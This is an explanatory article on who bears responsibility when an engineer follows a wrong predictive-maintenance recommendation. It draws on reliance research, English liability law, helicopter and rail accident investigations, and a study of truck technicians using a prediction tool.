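# Who is responsible when an engineer follows a wrong predictive-maintenance recommendation: independent judgement and deference to the system

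## What is a predictive-maintenance recommendation, and who acts on it?

Predictive maintenance means using sensor data to forecast a machine's condition and deciding from that forecast when to inspect or repair it. Under older policies, a plant either runs a machine until it breaks, which Hamilton and Ali (2026) call "fail-and-fix" in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, or services it on fixed dates whether or not it needs attention. Forecasting is attractive because a planned stop usually costs less than a breakdown, and a part with months of life left can stay in place.

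A predictive-maintenance recommendation may be an alert, a health score, an estimate of remaining life or advice to keep running the machine. It goes to an engineer employed by the organisation that runs or maintains the equipment, and the software comes from a supplier. If the engineer follows a wrong recommendation and the machine fails, someone has to decide what the engineer, the employer and the supplier are each responsible for. This is hard because an engineer who checked the advice and agreed with it may leave the same record as one who accepted it without reading it.

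### From sensor to work order

A predictive-maintenance recommendation begins with sensors on the machine. Accelerometers on a gearbox casing measure vibration, thermometers measure temperature, and a laboratory may count the metal particles in an oil sample. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) separates such condition-monitoring data from event data, which is the machine's history of breakdowns, repairs and replacements.

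A raw vibration signal can contain thousands of readings a second and is of little use unprocessed, so software reduces it to features, numbers that each describe one property of the signal. The root mean square gives the overall strength of the vibration. Kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a signal has sharp peaks, can reveal the repeated knock of a damaged surface. For gears, the useful features are at particular frequencies. A pinion (the smaller of two meshing gears) with 32 teeth, turning 25 times a second, brings teeth into contact 800 times a second, so its gear-mesh frequency is 800 Hz. Smaller peaks, called sidebands, lie on either side of the 800 Hz peak at intervals of 25 Hz. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) treats it as common knowledge that gear problems tend to raise the energy in the sidebands. An engineer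 who opens a vibration spectrum, the plot of vibration strength against frequency, looks at the sidebands first.

A model then turns the features into a prediction. The prediction may be a class, such as healthy or faulty, or a number, such as the remaining useful life, which Hamilton and Ali define as the estimated time an asset is likely to operate before it needs repair or replacement. Developers can build the model from the physics of wear, from experts' if-then rules or from past data. Data-driven models dominate recent research, but failure data are scarce because industrial machines seldom fail and owners generally repair them before they do. Many systems therefore train on healthy data alone. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal signals, it reproduces normal signals well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the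 size of the error serves as a measure of abnormality.

Somebody still has to choose how much abnormality triggers an alarm. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes process plants where human analysts set this threshold for each component, because nobody could read every recording. That decision is often an old one, and the engineer who receives the alert may never have met the person who set the threshold.

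Once a value crosses the threshold, software generates the advice. *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides the process into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. It requires the early blocks to label their output as good, bad or undetermined, but explicitly excludes how errors spread from one block to the next. A supplier can therefore conform to the standard without estimating how much a badly calibrated accelerometer would change the final advice.

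The engineer then decides what to do. John Coleman, a retired maintenance manager, writes in an article for Engineers Ireland, the Irish professional body, that "the prediction is not the decision." He imagines a system that recommends replacing a pump bearing within ten days. Before any work starts, someone has to check that the bearing is failing and needs replacing, that the plant can run safely in the meantime and that the right spare is in stock. Much of this information is not in the sensor data. Löwenmark and colleagues, who interviewed analysts at two Swedish process companies and an equipment supplier, likewise found that computers do most of the detecting, but people still make most of the judgements about severity, remaining life and what to do about a fault.

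The last step is the work order, which tells technicians what to do to which machine and when. Maintenance software can now draft one directly from a model's output. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises manufacturers to start with drafts only, and to keep the evidence, the human decision and the approval status visible before anyone releases the work. Advice to keep a machine running may produce no work order, so a single "accepted" in the log can be the only record that a person made a decision.

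### How a recommendation can be wrong

In a missed fault, the system reports no problem although a fault is developing. A common cause is a threshold set high to limit false alarms, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through the arithmetic for an extreme case. The design has 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, which makes 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit false alarms to one every ten days, each test may have a false-alarm probability of no more than about 1.16 × 10⁻¹¹, which requires a threshold 6.79 standard deviations from the healthy average. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next, a fault that shifts a sensor's average by three standard deviations would still cross the threshold every few hours. A fault that shifts it by only one would cross about once in nine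 years, which matters because slow faults stay small for a long time. A gearbox has far fewer channels, so its threshold can be lower, but whoever sets it faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. The usual remedy is to look for persistent deviations and trends as well as checking single readings.

A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the system reports a fault that does not exist. The typical cause is a harmless change in operating conditions. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) notes that a new load or a change in the weather can produce model errors indistinguishable from those of a real fault. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, study this problem in a simulated steel-rolling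 mill, where every new product changes the machine settings and so the data. They also show that a model that adapts to each change to prevent false alarms can adapt to a genuine failure in the same way and miss it. Sometimes a damaged cable causes the false alarm. Löwenmark and colleagues report that analysts consider fewer than 20% of alarms informative, which shapes what engineers come to expect from an alarm.

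In a wrong diagnosis, the system correctly detects a fault but misidentifies it. One component's vibration can mask another's. *A crayfish-optimized wavelet filter and its application to fault diagnosis* (2025) describes a test on a belt conveyor's two-stage gearbox with a fault that repeats 4.1 times a second. Interference from other components completely hid that frequency in the ordinary spectrum, and it stood out only after special filtering. An engineer who acts on a wrong diagnosis may replace an undamaged bearing and return the machine to work with a cracked gear.

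A system can identify the right fault and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the part's remaining life. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025) states that there can be "no exactitude" in such forecasts, since they require knowing in advance what duties the machine will perform. A forecast that assumes last month's load will overestimate remaining life if the plant takes on a rush order and runs the machine harder. The shortage of data also limits these forecasts, because few machines have run to failure with their sensors on, which leaves the model few complete histories from which to extrapolate.

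An engineer who acts on a false alarm wastes a shift and some parts. If the system misses a fault or overestimates a machine's remaining life, and the engineer follows it, people keep working beside a machine that is about to break. Most of the hard questions about responsibility arise in the second case.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for a breakdown are often asking different questions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take over a set of distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

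- Causal responsibility: a person is causally responsible for a failure if something he did, or failed to do, was one of its causes.
- Role responsibility: a person is role-responsible for the tasks and duties that come with his job.
- Moral responsibility: a person is morally responsible for an outcome if he helped to cause it, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it, and he deserves blame if he also fell short of a duty or of the care he owed to others.
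- Legal responsibility: a person is legally responsible if the law can make him pay compensation or punish him.

These senses of responsibility overlap, but an engineer can be a cause of an accident without deserving blame for it. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for legal liability. In a companion paper, *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) allow an exception that is directly relevant to employers. The law can hold one party vicariously responsible for another's wrong even if that party did nothing to cause it.

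Although the software can have tasks and be a cause of the failure, it cannot owe a duty, deserve blame or pay damages, so pointing to its recommendation does not settle who is responsible. Porter and colleagues worry more that injured people and investigators tend to hold the nearest human operator responsible. That operator becomes what the literature calls a "liability sink", absorbing liability for decisions that designers and managers made long before. Their medical example is a clinician who follows a mistaken AI treatment recommendation. A maintenance engineer who accepts a mistaken forecast is in much the same position.

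### Judgement and deference

An engineer exercises independent judgement when he weighs the recommendation against other evidence and has the knowledge, time and authority to reject it. He defers when he accepts the recommendation because the system gave it, without weighing other evidence.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange draws a similar distinction between two attitudes to a system that has proved more reliable than its user. In AI preemptionism, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. In the total evidence view, the user weighs the output alongside those reasons and may give it considerable weight. Lange calls both attitudes deference, but here the engineer defers only when the output replaces the engineer's own reasons. Deference in this narrower sense can be reasonable, because if the system is right more often than the user, mixing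 in the user's own opinion will on average make the answer worse.

Lange's main reply is that a reliable system may still not have considered everything its user knows, though its good track record makes it tempting to assume it has. He thinks users should follow such a system by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system probably did not consider. This last situation is common in maintenance. For example, an oil analysis may sit in a laboratory's email and never enter the monitoring database.

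The definition of judgement includes knowledge, time and authority because a reviewer can sign off on a system's output without the practical capacity to judge it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". An engineer who has to clear 60 recommendations before the end of a shift may be in that position regardless of his job description. Deference can also come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant.

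Whatever its source, deference can end in the same click on "accept" as the most careful judgement. This is partly a point of logic. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance on a system as

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

where y_AI is the system's recommendation, y_H is what the person would have recommended alone, and a is the final decision. Reliance is the probability that the person goes with the system *given that the two disagree*. Where they agree the quantity has no definition, since the decision would have been the same with or without the advice.

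*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, distinguishes the agreement fraction from the switch fraction. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which people end up agreeing with the system, and the switch fraction is the share in which they change their first answer after seeing its advice. Only the switch fraction shows whether the advice changed anyone's answer, and to calculate it experimenters must record the first answer before revealing the recommendation. Two-stage designs of this kind have become standard in recent studies. A plant whose software displays the recommendation and an "accept" button, with no earlier step, collects only the agreement fraction. If its log shows that an engineer accepted 98% of recommendations, he may have judged all of them for himself or none.

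### The gearbox that failed on day nine

In an invented example, a monitoring system tracks a gearbox that drives a conveyor. The system has detected some wear, and its recommendation is that the gearbox can run for another 30 days. The engineer accepts the recommendation and the conveyor keeps running. On the ninth day, the gearbox breaks apart and injures a worker nearby. The example has two versions, each with a different engineer.

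Before accepting the recommendation, Engineer A studied the vibration spectrum and compared the sidebands around the gear-mesh frequency with the previous month's. He also read the laboratory's oil-sample report, which the monitoring system does not receive. The sidebands had not grown, and the metal content of the oil was steady. He recorded both findings as his reasons for agreeing with the 30-day estimate.

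Engineer B opened the recommendation and accepted it within 20 seconds. He looked at nothing else and wrote nothing down.

The machine, the advice and the outcome are the same in both cases, and the maintenance software records "accepted" for each. Both men had the same role and contributed to the outcome in the same way. If B had checked properly, he would have found the same steady sidebands and unremarkable oil, and would probably have accepted the recommendation anyway. This complicates the immediate intuition that B is the guilty one. Whether accepting was a reasonable risk is a separate question that depends on the probability of failure and the costs of stopping the machine and of leaving it running.

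### What each party may seek

The injured worker, the employer, the supplier and the engineer all have a stake once the gearbox has failed. English law is a convenient starting point because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in 2026. The statement does not bind the courts, but lawyers expect it to influence them.

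The injured worker may claim compensation from any of the other three. A claim against the engineer or the supplier could allege negligence. The supplier may also face product liability, which requires a defective product but no proof of negligence. If the worker was himself at fault, a court can reduce his damages. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that such fault "can reduce but not extinguish" liability.

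The employer is likely to be both defendant and claimant. It has lost a gearbox and some production, and may try to recover those losses from the supplier. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that a contract between provider and user will often settle how they share such risks. If the employer has compensated the worker, it can also claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage under the UK Parliament's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* (1978). The Act gives this right to every party liable for that damage, so the supplier can use it against the employer too. The supplier will also want to enforce any limits in the contract, and to show that the employer ignored its instructions or used the system on a machine for which nobody had validated it.

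Unless he was also hurt, the engineer has little to gain and could lose his savings, his job, his professional standing and, in a serious case, his freedom. He will want his employer to pay any compensation, and investigators to focus on the people who chose the system, set its thresholds and decided his workload, rather than on him.

The difference between A and B matters more in some of these claims than in others. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the taskforce's statement, explains that an employer cannot be vicariously liable for the software, which is not a legal person, but can be for an employee who negligently misuses it. Such a claim depends on what the engineer did, so A's notes would help his employer to resist it. An employer also owes its workers a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, meaning that it stays liable for the duty's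 performance whoever or whatever carries it out. The taskforce thinks an employer in breach of this duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI, so A's careful notes may help very little against that claim.

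## What have investigations found after failures that monitoring missed?

Two helicopter accidents in the North Sea and a freight-train derailment in Ohio left unusually full records of what monitoring equipment showed before a failure and how people responded. In each case, the equipment detected some sign of the fault while there was still time to act, but the machine stayed in service.

None of the three systems used machine learning. They caught metal particles, or compared a temperature or vibration level with a preset limit. They are still relevant to predictive maintenance because people with other duties had to decide, from a warning or a clean result, whether to keep the machine running. The main difference is that an engineer can check a temperature against a limit, but would find it much harder to check the output of a learned model. We can therefore learn a good deal from these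 cases about what can go wrong once a person receives a model's output, but little about errors inside the model.

### G-REDL, 2009

On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, broke up while it was carrying 14 passengers from the Miller oil platform to Aberdeen. The rotor came away and the helicopter fell into the sea, killing all 16 people on board. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, traced the break-up to a fatigue crack in a planet gear of the epicyclic module, the part of the gearbox that slows the drive on its way to the rotor. As government inspectors, they worked only to prevent further accidents and had no remit to apportion blame. Sheriff Principal Derek Pyle then held a public inquiry in Aberdeen, whose conclusions were not binding. In *Fatal Accident Inquiry* (2014), he explained that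 it was not his role to search for fault either, but that he would not hesitate to express it if he found it.

The gearbox contained magnetic chip detectors, plugs that catch metal particles shed by worn parts. A Health and Usage Monitoring System (HUMS) recorded each detection, along with vibration data, on a card that engineers downloaded between flights. On 25 March, a week before the crash, an engineer at the operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, saw from the download that the epicyclic module's detector had registered a chip. The helicopter had already left on its next flights. When it returned, engineers inspected the detectors and found nothing. They took the helicopter out of service to investigate further, and a later check of the epicyclic detector revealed one small metal particle.

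In this situation, task 60-00-00-212 in the maintenance manual required the engineers to remove the epicyclic module, collect and analyse all the particles and, if they fell outside set limits, send the module to the manufacturer, Eurocopter. Bond's engineers never did this, largely because of some telephone calls. Bond's HUMS specialist had rung his counterpart at Eurocopter about an abnormal vibration trend on a bevel gear in the main module, a different part of the gearbox, and mentioned the particle during the calls. Witnesses from the two companies later gave conflicting accounts of the conversations, and Pyle could not decide which to believe. He did find that the Eurocopter specialist thought the metal had come from the main module and, more seriously, that the specialist and his colleagues believed Bond had already carried out the task.

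Eurocopter therefore advised Bond to follow a different work card, which required an engineer to inspect the particle and decide whether its size or form ruled out a return to service. The engineer misidentified the particle, and Bond declared the gearbox serviceable. The vibration trend that had prompted the calls turned out to be a false alarm, and it may have helped keep attention on the main module while the real fault was growing in the epicyclic module.

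After the warning, the engineers decided as an extra precaution to inspect the epicyclic and main-module detectors at every shutdown for the next 25 flying hours. They continued for 36 hours, until the day of the crash. They also inspected the oil filter and drained the oil through filter paper. No more particles appeared on the detectors. But a ring of magnets inside the gearbox could trap debris before it reached a detector, and Jarvis and Sleight listed that ring among the factors that contributed to the accident. The clean inspections were therefore weaker evidence of a healthy gearbox than they must have seemed, because the engineers were repeating a test that could miss the fault. The task in the manual would have opened the module and exposed the magnets.

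Bond admitted at the inquiry that it should have performed the task. In mitigation, its counsel submitted that the epicyclic detectors "did not have a high profile", and that manufacturer and operator were jointly responsible for ensuring that recognised procedures were followed, a point Eurocopter accepted. Pyle thought both submissions correct but gave them no weight. He wrote that the industry's primary rule is that engineers work by the book, and "there can therefore be no excuse for not doing so." His formal findings record that the misunderstanding with Eurocopter contributed to the omission, but this did not reduce Bond's responsibility. He also noted that the proper way to raise a possible fault with the manufacturer was on one of two written forms, and that nobody had used either.

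That responsibility was the company's. The sheriff judged the engineers much less harshly, as he thought they had all tried to do their jobs as diligently as they could. He rejected the accusations by the families' solicitor that the engineers had a "tick-box mentality" and that their managers were incompetent. His views of the company and the engineers are consistent, because Bond's failure in its role responsibility did not by itself make any of its engineers morally responsible.

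Advice from software would probably have fared no better than advice from the manufacturer's own specialist. But Pyle's reasoning depends on the manual having prescribed a specific task for a specific finding. An engineer who receives a 30-day life estimate for a worn gearbox may have no such instruction, in which case "by the book" is a much less decisive standard.

The inquiry did not establish that the correct task would have saved the helicopter. The sheriff concluded that it might well have led Bond to remove the gearbox, but that nobody had proved this on the balance of probabilities, a standard he had described to witnesses as 51% against 49%. Mark Jarvis told the inquiry that if Bond had opened the module and found enough material to reject the gearbox, the defective parts would have come out of service, but he could not say that Bond would have found enough. Counsel for Bond and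 for the Crown agreed, and the Crown pointed out that no further chips had appeared during the period of close monitoring. Emmanuel Mermoz, Eurocopter's senior transmission expert, described earlier cases, between 2001 and 2009, in which operators had found few or no particles on the epicyclic magnets and many elsewhere in the gearbox. The sheriff accepted that these cases pointed to more debris somewhere in G-REDL's gearbox, but they did not show that there would have been enough to reject it.

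Mermoz also observed that the matter was in doubt only because Bond had not followed the procedure. The same difficulty will arise whenever someone skips a check, because skipping it removes the best evidence of what it would have found. In this case, the uncertainty favoured Bond.

The inspectors, Jarvis and Sleight, could not determine the precise origin of the crack in the gear. It may have come from spalling, a form of fatigue in which surfaces that roll against each other shed small pieces of metal. But the damage did not quite match the usual pattern of spalling, and they could not discount a defect in the metal or damage from foreign debris. The fragment of gear that might have shown the cause was still on the seabed. The sheriff, Pyle, nevertheless decided that spalling was the more probable cause. Mermoz had explained that a material defect would have been expected to become apparent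 within the first 200 flying hours, and this gear had done 3,600. Jarvis had also repeatedly called the chance of such a defect low. Pyle acknowledged that Mermoz worked for a company with an interest in ruling out a flaw in its own product, but he found the evidence measured and believed it.

The choice mattered because only spalling could connect the crash to Bond's maintenance. If the metal had been defective from the start, the omitted task would have been irrelevant. The sheriff added that under the criminal standard of proof he would have had to find a reasonable doubt about spalling, and he hoped this might help explain the Lord Advocate's decision not to prosecute.

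The two investigations also weighed the maintenance differently. The inspectors were less sure than the sheriff that spalling was to blame, yet they listed the handling of the particle as a contributory factor without qualification. The sheriff said the maintenance "possibly – but only possibly" resulted in the crash. An accident inspector can call an action contributory because it removed a chance to catch the fault, whereas but-for causation requires that the chance would probably have succeeded. Reading an accident report's contributory factors as legal causes would therefore overstate the case against the engineers.

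### G-WNSR, 2016

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter was about four feet above the helideck of the West Franklin platform when it began to spin to the right. The crew put it down heavily, and it came to rest near the edge of the deck. None of the 11 people on board was injured. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), a bearing on the shaft that changes the pitch of the tail rotor blades had failed and damaged the mechanism that moves the blades.

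HUMS had detected the failing bearing the day before. The evidence was in a diagnostic tool separate from the main software. This tool expressed the vibration energy of the tail gearbox bearings as a ratio to that helicopter's own baseline. The baseline was nominally 1, and the alert limit was 1.75. During the last flight of 27 December, the ratio rose to just over 17, nearly ten times the limit.

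The licensed engineer who downloaded the data that evening first checked the main software, which reported no exceedances and showed green throughout. He then opened the separate tool, which, unlike the main software, had no alert for readings over the limit, so he had to find them on a graph. The graph covered 82 days. The two largest readings fell within the final hour, which took up about one two-thousandth of the graph's width, and were hardly visible at the right-hand edge. The vertical axis had rescaled to fit them, which moved the red limit line from its usual place near the top of the graph towards the bottom.

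He noticed that the line was in the wrong place and called over a colleague, also a licensed engineer. They suspected an exceedance and tried several times to enlarge the end of the graph, without success. In the main software, a user could zoom in by dragging the mouse to the right and either down or up. In the separate tool, dragging down and to the right zoomed in, but dragging up and to the right zoomed out. The manufacturer's guide and the training course taught the downward drag but did not mention that the upward one would zoom out in the tool. When no peak appeared, the two men put the strange graph down to a software glitch.

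The first engineer was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before he signed off the helicopter. He then finished the scheduled maintenance and personally checked the safety-critical work. By the time he came to the paperwork, at about 23:45, he had forgotten. Earlier in the shift he had gone home to meet the police about an attempted break-in at his garage, and had come away upset. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch thought he had probably forgotten because he was upset and absorbed in the physical checks. The operator's HUMS specialists in Norway found the exceedances during their routine review the next day and rang Aberdeen at 13:11, about four and a half hours after the accident.

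The operator's flowchart for reviewing HUMS data left out the tail gearbox tool, so an engineer who followed it exactly would not have opened the graph or caught the fault. This engineer opened it because the trainers taught the tool and engineers routinely used it. The procedure also told him to inform the specialists in Norway if the system generated an alert. Technical support was available at all hours, so he could have called them about an unexplained graph, but by then he and his colleague had partly convinced themselves that there was no alert to report.

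The Air Accidents Investigation Branch attributed the missed warning mainly to the design of the display and the zoom function, compounded by the forgotten note. A second qualified engineer misread the same graph, but the investigators did not treat this as independent evidence that the graph was at fault, because the two men had worked through the puzzle together and each had strengthened the other's belief in a glitch. The defect in the interface is well established without the second misreading.

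Causation is far clearer in this case than in G-REDL. The investigators concluded that if anyone had detected the exceedance, the operator would have replaced the bearing before releasing the helicopter. The manufacturer had issued a better program in May 2015, which listed every exceedance on its opening page. The operator was trialling it, but the maintenance manual revision needed to use it did not arrive until March 2017. The manufacturer had raised the limit for this ratio from 1.75 to 2.5 in the new program because an earlier production problem had caused many false alerts, and it restored the lower limit after the accident. A reading of 17 would have exceeded either limit, so the higher limit made no difference here.

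The delay in reading the data mattered more. On the morning of the accident, HUMS recorded 12 more sets of readings on the flight out, the last nine of them over the limit, but nobody could see them until the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. The crew also had a warning when the helicopter swung 45° to the right as it lifted off from another platform. They landed again, tried the controls, found them normal and blamed the wind. The investigators cite a 2012 study by the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, of a method closer to machine learning, which compares several measurements at once with a statistical model of normal behaviour across a fleet of aircraft. The study concluded that the method could detect tail rotor defects, but was unlikely to do so much earlier than the end of the flight before the one on which the part failed. A more sensitive model of this kind would have done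 little to help the crew of G-WNSR unless someone had checked its output between flights.

The engineer's conduct does not fit easily under either deference or independent judgement. The main software gave a clean result, but he used independent judgement in checking a second source, seeing that something was wrong and asking for another opinion. He then did not follow his concern through. He made only a mental note of his doubt, and investigators know about it because he told his managers as soon as he came in the next day. Otherwise, the release paperwork would have suggested that he had simply accepted the software's result and signed.

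### East Palestine, 2023

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed at East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Nobody died, but the fire forced about 2,100 residents out of their homes for five days. The railway regulator examined the derailment, as did the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. A federal statute prevents claimants from using any part of the regulator's report in a civil action for damages over the accident.

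Trackside detectors use infrared sensors to measure how much hotter each bearing is than the surrounding air. A sound bearing is usually 20 to 25°F hotter. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) lists the readings for the failed bearing at the last 11 detectors. The first nine were between 21 and 44°F, and the ninth, at Sebring, was 38°F. At Salem, at 8:13 pm, the reading was 103°F. At East Palestine, about 19 miles and 39 minutes later, it was 253°F. That reading set off an alarm in the locomotive cab, where the driver was already braking for a red signal. The train derailed roughly a minute later.

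The railroad's alert categories determined what happened after the Salem reading. A bearing more than 200°F above the air temperature triggered an "absolute" alert, which went by radio to the train crew and electronically to a monitoring desk. Lesser warnings went only to the desk. They covered a bearing between 170 and 200°F above the air temperature, one 115°F hotter than its partner on the same axle, and one whose temperature was trending upwards or had jumped between detectors. The Salem reading was 103°F, well short of 170°F. The partner bearing read 20°F at both Sebring and East Palestine. If it read about the same at Salem, the difference was about 83°F, which was also below the 115°F threshold. Only the jump from 38 to 103°F met the criteria for a warning, and it produced a non-critical alert with the code 953.

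One analyst was on duty, working a 12-hour shift from home and watching alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network. He told the Federal Railroad Administration that at about 8:13 he was dealing with three absolute alerts on other trains and did not notice the 953. Good Morning America reported that the analyst had "deemed it non-critical", but the software had classified the alert before it reached him, and he never assessed it. The broadcaster also gave 115°F as the temperature at which the railroad's policies required a train to stop, although in the regulator's account it is the temperature difference between two bearings that triggers a non-critical alert. The first error matters more for responsibility, because it presents a software setting as one man's decision to dismiss a warning.

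Even if the analyst had seen the alert, he would not have had to stop the train. Norfolk Southern required an inspection after code 853, which indicated a bearing trending hot over several detectors, but not after code 953, the one he missed. The NTSB concludes in *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, an illustrated digest of its full report, that noticing the alert would not have prevented the derailment. The analyst had told investigators that he would have followed the rules and watched for further alerts from the next detectors on the route, the first of which was at East Palestine.

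The board's conclusion is probably right, though it depends on how one reads those rules. The Federal Railroad Administration lists three steps for a 953: monitor the bearing, talk to the train crew and e-mail the network operations centre. The rules set no time limit for any step and did not tell the operations centre what to do with the e-mail. Still, an analyst who promptly called the crew would have given them more than half an hour's notice of a bearing that had warmed by 65°F between two detectors. They might have carried on, since no rule told them to stop, or they might have stopped to look. The analyst's account of what he would have done does not mention calling the crew. His account is the best evidence available, but he was describing his likely behaviour after the event. The regulator was less categorical than the board. It thought that the desk's procedures and its staffing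 of one analyst per shift may both have contributed, and that a compulsory stop after the 953 might have allowed the crew to find the bearing in time.

The two agencies also judged the detectors differently. The Federal Railroad Administration tested the relevant ones, found that they worked as designed and concluded that they had not contributed to the accident. The NTSB criticised the design. A detector measures the temperature of the outside of a bearing, which heat from inside may take 30 to 60 minutes to reach. When the Salem detector recorded 103°F, a security camera that the railroad did not own and could not view was filming flames and sparks at the same bearing. The detector met its specification, but its reading badly understated the danger. An investigation that checks only whether a monitoring system was working properly can therefore miss a weakness in its design.

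### Would the right response have changed the outcome?

In these three cases, how badly a person performed is a poor guide to how much difference it made, so an investigator has to establish the two separately. Bond's departure from a mandatory procedure was the plainest breach, yet nobody could prove that compliance would have saved the helicopter. The S-92A engineer did more than his employer's flowchart required and was honest about his lapse, yet a correct response from him would most clearly have prevented the accident. At East Palestine the analyst overlooked an alert, but the train would probably still have derailed if he had seen it and followed the rule for that alert.

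The people involved also had very different opportunities to exercise independent judgement. Bond's engineers had the particle and knew which tasks they had done, while Eurocopter was advising by telephone and misunderstood both. If anyone had set the facts out in writing, the engineers would have been better placed than Eurocopter to see that the advice did not fit. The S-92A engineer in Aberdeen had the authority to hold the helicopter back and sensed that he might need to, but the display hid the number that would have settled the question. The railroad analyst had the least opportunity. He was handling more urgent alerts, he could not see the flames, and the code on his screen indicated that the bearing did not need an inspection.

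Because of these differences, the same remedy would not have worked in every case. After the S-92A accident, the operator corrected its flowchart and required a second licensed engineer to check the data before releasing a helicopter. A second check could also have caught Bond's omission, if the checker had consulted the manual rather than just confirming that someone had followed the manufacturer's advice. It would have done little at East Palestine, where a second analyst applying the same rule could have noticed the alert and still let the train continue. The NTSB therefore recommended research and regulation on alert thresholds, detector spacing and how railroads respond to detector readings. Under the rules in force that night, the analyst could have made a real difference only by calling the crew at once and urging them to stop, which Norfolk Southern did not require him to do.

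## How do engineers use these recommendations in practice?

Accident investigations start with a failure, so they cannot show how engineers treat recommendations when nothing breaks. The best evidence on that comes from trucking. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) studied several hundred technicians who maintain heavy-duty trucks for a large US consumer-goods company. The technicians decide whether an engine needs repair, so their role is much like that of the engineer in the gearbox example.

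### Truck technicians before and after a prediction tool

A truck in this fleet produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and ten fault codes a day, and a typical technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. Technicians interpreted these data unaided until March 2020, when the company bought a tool that Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It turned the measurements and codes technicians already had into alerts that a component was likely to fail, but did not account for repair costs. A fleet management team, not the algorithm, labelled each type of alert as high or medium severity.

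The high-severity alerts were informative but far from conclusive. They preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks without one. Since an engine broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks, these figures imply that roughly one high-severity alert in eight was followed by a breakdown. Some of the other trucks with alerts would have broken down if technicians had not repaired them.

Harris and Yellen tested whether the alerts changed what technicians did by comparing the six months before the tool arrived with a 20-month period that began a year after it arrived. Because a truck that triggers an alert may have obvious symptoms, and a technician might have repaired it anyway, they trained a model to identify which of the earlier weeks would have triggered a high-severity alert. In those weeks, the probability of a repair rose by 8.3 percentage points from the previous week, even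 though technicians saw no alerts. Once the tool was in use, the probability rose by 26.3 points in weeks with a high-severity alert. They estimate that the alert itself caused the difference of 18.0 points, which is large compared with the 10.5% of truck-weeks in which technicians repaired an engine.

Even so, technicians repaired the engine in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. That figure is roughly the ordinary repair rate plus 8.3 points for symptoms that technicians already recognised and 18.0 points for the alert itself. Technicians would therefore probably have made about half of these repairs without the alert. Anyone judging the tool from a log of only alerts and repairs would have credited it with all of them.

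Technicians may have had good reasons for leaving the other trucks alone. In Harris and Yellen's model, a technician repairs an engine when

ρ > c / B,

where ρ is the probability of a breakdown as he sees it, c is the cost of the repair and B is the cost of a breakdown. The cost of a repair includes lost time on the road and the strain on a busy workshop, and the full model also allows for the effect of a repair on later weeks. After the tool arrived, the threshold c / B averaged 11.5%, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. A truck with a breakdown risk of 12%, or even 20%, was therefore worth repairing in some weeks and not in others. During the pandemic, when parts were scarce, a technician could believe an alert and still sensibly send the truck out.

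### The value of no alert

Harris and Yellen inferred from the repairs how risky technicians thought each truck was, then tested those inferred beliefs against actual breakdowns using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If we pick at random one week in which a truck broke down and one in which a truck did not, the AUC is the probability that the technician rated the first as riskier. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1. Technicians scored 0.598 without the tool and 0.704 with it, while a machine-learning model trained on the fleet's data scored 0.779.

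This improvement doesn't show in the fleet's raw totals, as repairs and breakdowns were about as frequent after the tool arrived as before. But the average work order had become about 20% more expensive, and workshops were busier. Harris and Yellen therefore simulated 500,000 truck-years with costs held at their earlier level. In the simulation, technicians with the tool saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown cost $5,000, and $480 if it cost $10,000. This was about 85% of what they could have saved by knowing the true risk.

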